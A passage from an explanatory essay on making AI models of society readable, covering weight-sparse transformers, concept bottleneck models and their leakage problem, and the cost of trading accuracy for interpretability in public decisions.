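A commenter called this very false for most kinds of skill. People speak grammatically without being able to state the rules, and a good researcher often can't explain why one project looks more promising than another. The author answered that people can retrieve, understand and use parts of their world models such as "cat", "tree" and "grammar", along with everything else they consciously know, including all of science. The commenter replied that science is a poor example because scientists have to explain each step to one another, while what happens inside one scientist's head may be much harder to interpret.

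They are partly talking about different things. Someone can use the concept of trust in an argument without knowing how she decides whom to trust, and being able to use it may be enough for an official who has to defend a policy. But the official's concept of trust is readable to her because she already has the mind that uses it. That doesn't show that anyone could write it down in a form that a stranger or a court could check.

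The commenter also asked whether a readable model could compete. He guessed, with what he called huge uncertainty, that a version of GPT-10 as readable as a person's own world model would be about as useful as an ordinary GPT-6. His guess isn't based on an experiment, but losing four generations of capability would be an enormous drawback.

### Networks with few connections

Other researchers keep the neural network but change how they train it. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to many others. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that they had trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. This forces the network to develop with few connections, unlike sparse autoencoders, which researchers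 use to find readable pieces in a network that has already been trained.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same mark that opened it, single or double. They could trace the whole mechanism for this task. One neuron detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double, and an attention head carried the answer to the end of the text. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

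Gao and colleagues estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of similar ability. At that rate, a training run that would normally cost $100 million would cost at least $10 billion. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Even the small networks in the Social World Model have 8 billion weights each.

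Better hardware and methods might make this training more efficient. But nothing in the training makes the network use human concepts. Although this isn't a problem with quotation marks, researchers studying a model of society might trace every connection to a neuron and still not know what the neuron stands for.

### Networks with named concepts

A *concept bottleneck* deals with that problem. Engineers choose a list of concepts and train the network to estimate each one first, then make its prediction from those estimates alone. To predict whether a family will move, the network might estimate whether the rent is too high, whether the home is overcrowded and whether the children are settled at school. An official who knows that one of these estimates is wrong can correct it and see how the prediction changes.

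Koh and colleagues introduced the modern version in 2020, using X-rays and bird photographs. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun and colleagues, 2025) extended it to language models and reported that they classified text about as well as ordinary models did. In February 2026 the start-up Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a general language model built on a similar principle, and claimed that it had about 90 per cent of the ability of existing models. The model has about 33,000 concepts that people named in advance, about 100,000 that it found during training, and a remainder that belongs to neither group. This looser design probably helps accuracy, but it means that people again have to interpret unnamed features.

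A named concept can also carry information that its name doesn't suggest, which researchers call *leakage*. Suppose the network estimates overcrowding on a scale from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as "overcrowded". Two equally crowded families should both get 0.8. But if recent immigrants in the data moved more often, and one of the families immigrated recently, training may push that family's estimate up to 0.9 because this improves the final prediction. Both families are still correctly labeled "overcrowded", so checking the labels wouldn't reveal that the estimate also carries information about who is a recent immigrant.

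This happens in practice. Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that a network's graded estimates of a few concepts could help predict things unrelated to those concepts. Engineers can reduce leakage by rounding every estimate to yes or no, but this also removes real differences, such as that between a slightly crowded home and a very crowded one. They can also replace the estimates with labels from people who have visited the homes. If accuracy falls from 85 to 78 per cent, the lost 7 points came from either those real differences or leakage, and further tests would have to separate them.

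For a model of society, the list of concepts is the weakest part. If nobody thought to include lodgers without a written lease, the network must either leave them out or encode them within another concept, where readers won't see them.

### What each approach gives up

| Approach | What people can read | Who checks it | Accuracy or ability given up | What researchers have demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
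| Audited world model | Causes, effects and safety limits | Experts check the model, software checks the proof | Unknown for society; wide ranges lead to cautious decisions | Proofs for software and some engineered systems |
| Imitative generalisation | Written hypotheses | People who judge and use them | Whatever people can't learn to use | No large working system |
| Standalone world model | A structured program | Anyone able to study the code | Unknown; one guess is four generations of GPT | Part of the theory |
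| Sparse weights | Small circuits | Interpretability researchers | 100 to 1,000 times the computing for similar ability | Simple tasks in small models of code |
| Named concepts | Intermediate estimates and their effect on the answer | People who know the concepts and can label cases | Little in some classification tasks; about 10 per cent by Guide Labs' account | Classification and one general language model |

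The approaches with working examples either keep a neural network or model something other than society. The two that would produce a fully readable account of a large subject are still mostly ideas. Extracting such an account from an existing network may not be easier. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* describes an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then wrote about the tower as if it were in Rome, but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome, so the fact evidently wasn't stored in one place.

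### Would a readable model stay in use?

A readable model sometimes sacrifices little accuracy. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 research teams tried to predict how children's lives in the United States would turn out, using thousands of facts about each family. Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020 that the best entries predicted only slightly better than a simple model with four factors. A city should use the simple model when the difference is that small. But the teams had data on only a few thousand families, and a system trained on far more might find patterns that they couldn't.

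Where the opaque model predicts better, the readable one will be hard to defend, because its cost is visible every year and its benefit may not be. Suppose the readable model makes ten more mistakes a year, at €1 million each, while the opaque model has a 5 per cent chance each year of a €300 million disaster that someone reading the readable model would have foreseen. The expected cost of disasters is €15 million a year, so the readable model is the better choice by €5 million a year. But there is about a 60 per cent chance of no disaster in the first ten years, in which case the readable model will appear to have wasted €100 million.

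Competition makes it harder to give up accuracy for readability. A bank that does so may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a government may worry about falling behind another. ARIA's programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only subject to a check like the one Dalrymple and colleagues describe. Ammann says that timely international agreement has become less likely, and that the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

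A city could use both models. It would officially base decisions on the readable one and use the opaque one to find cases where the two disagree, much as psychologists used Centaur to find what their theory had missed. Staff would investigate each disagreement and add a rule to the readable model if they found a reason they could check. The arrangement would fail if officials habitually followed the opaque model and used the readable one to justify their decisions. The city could watch for this by recording how often officials side with the opaque model before anyone has found such a reason.
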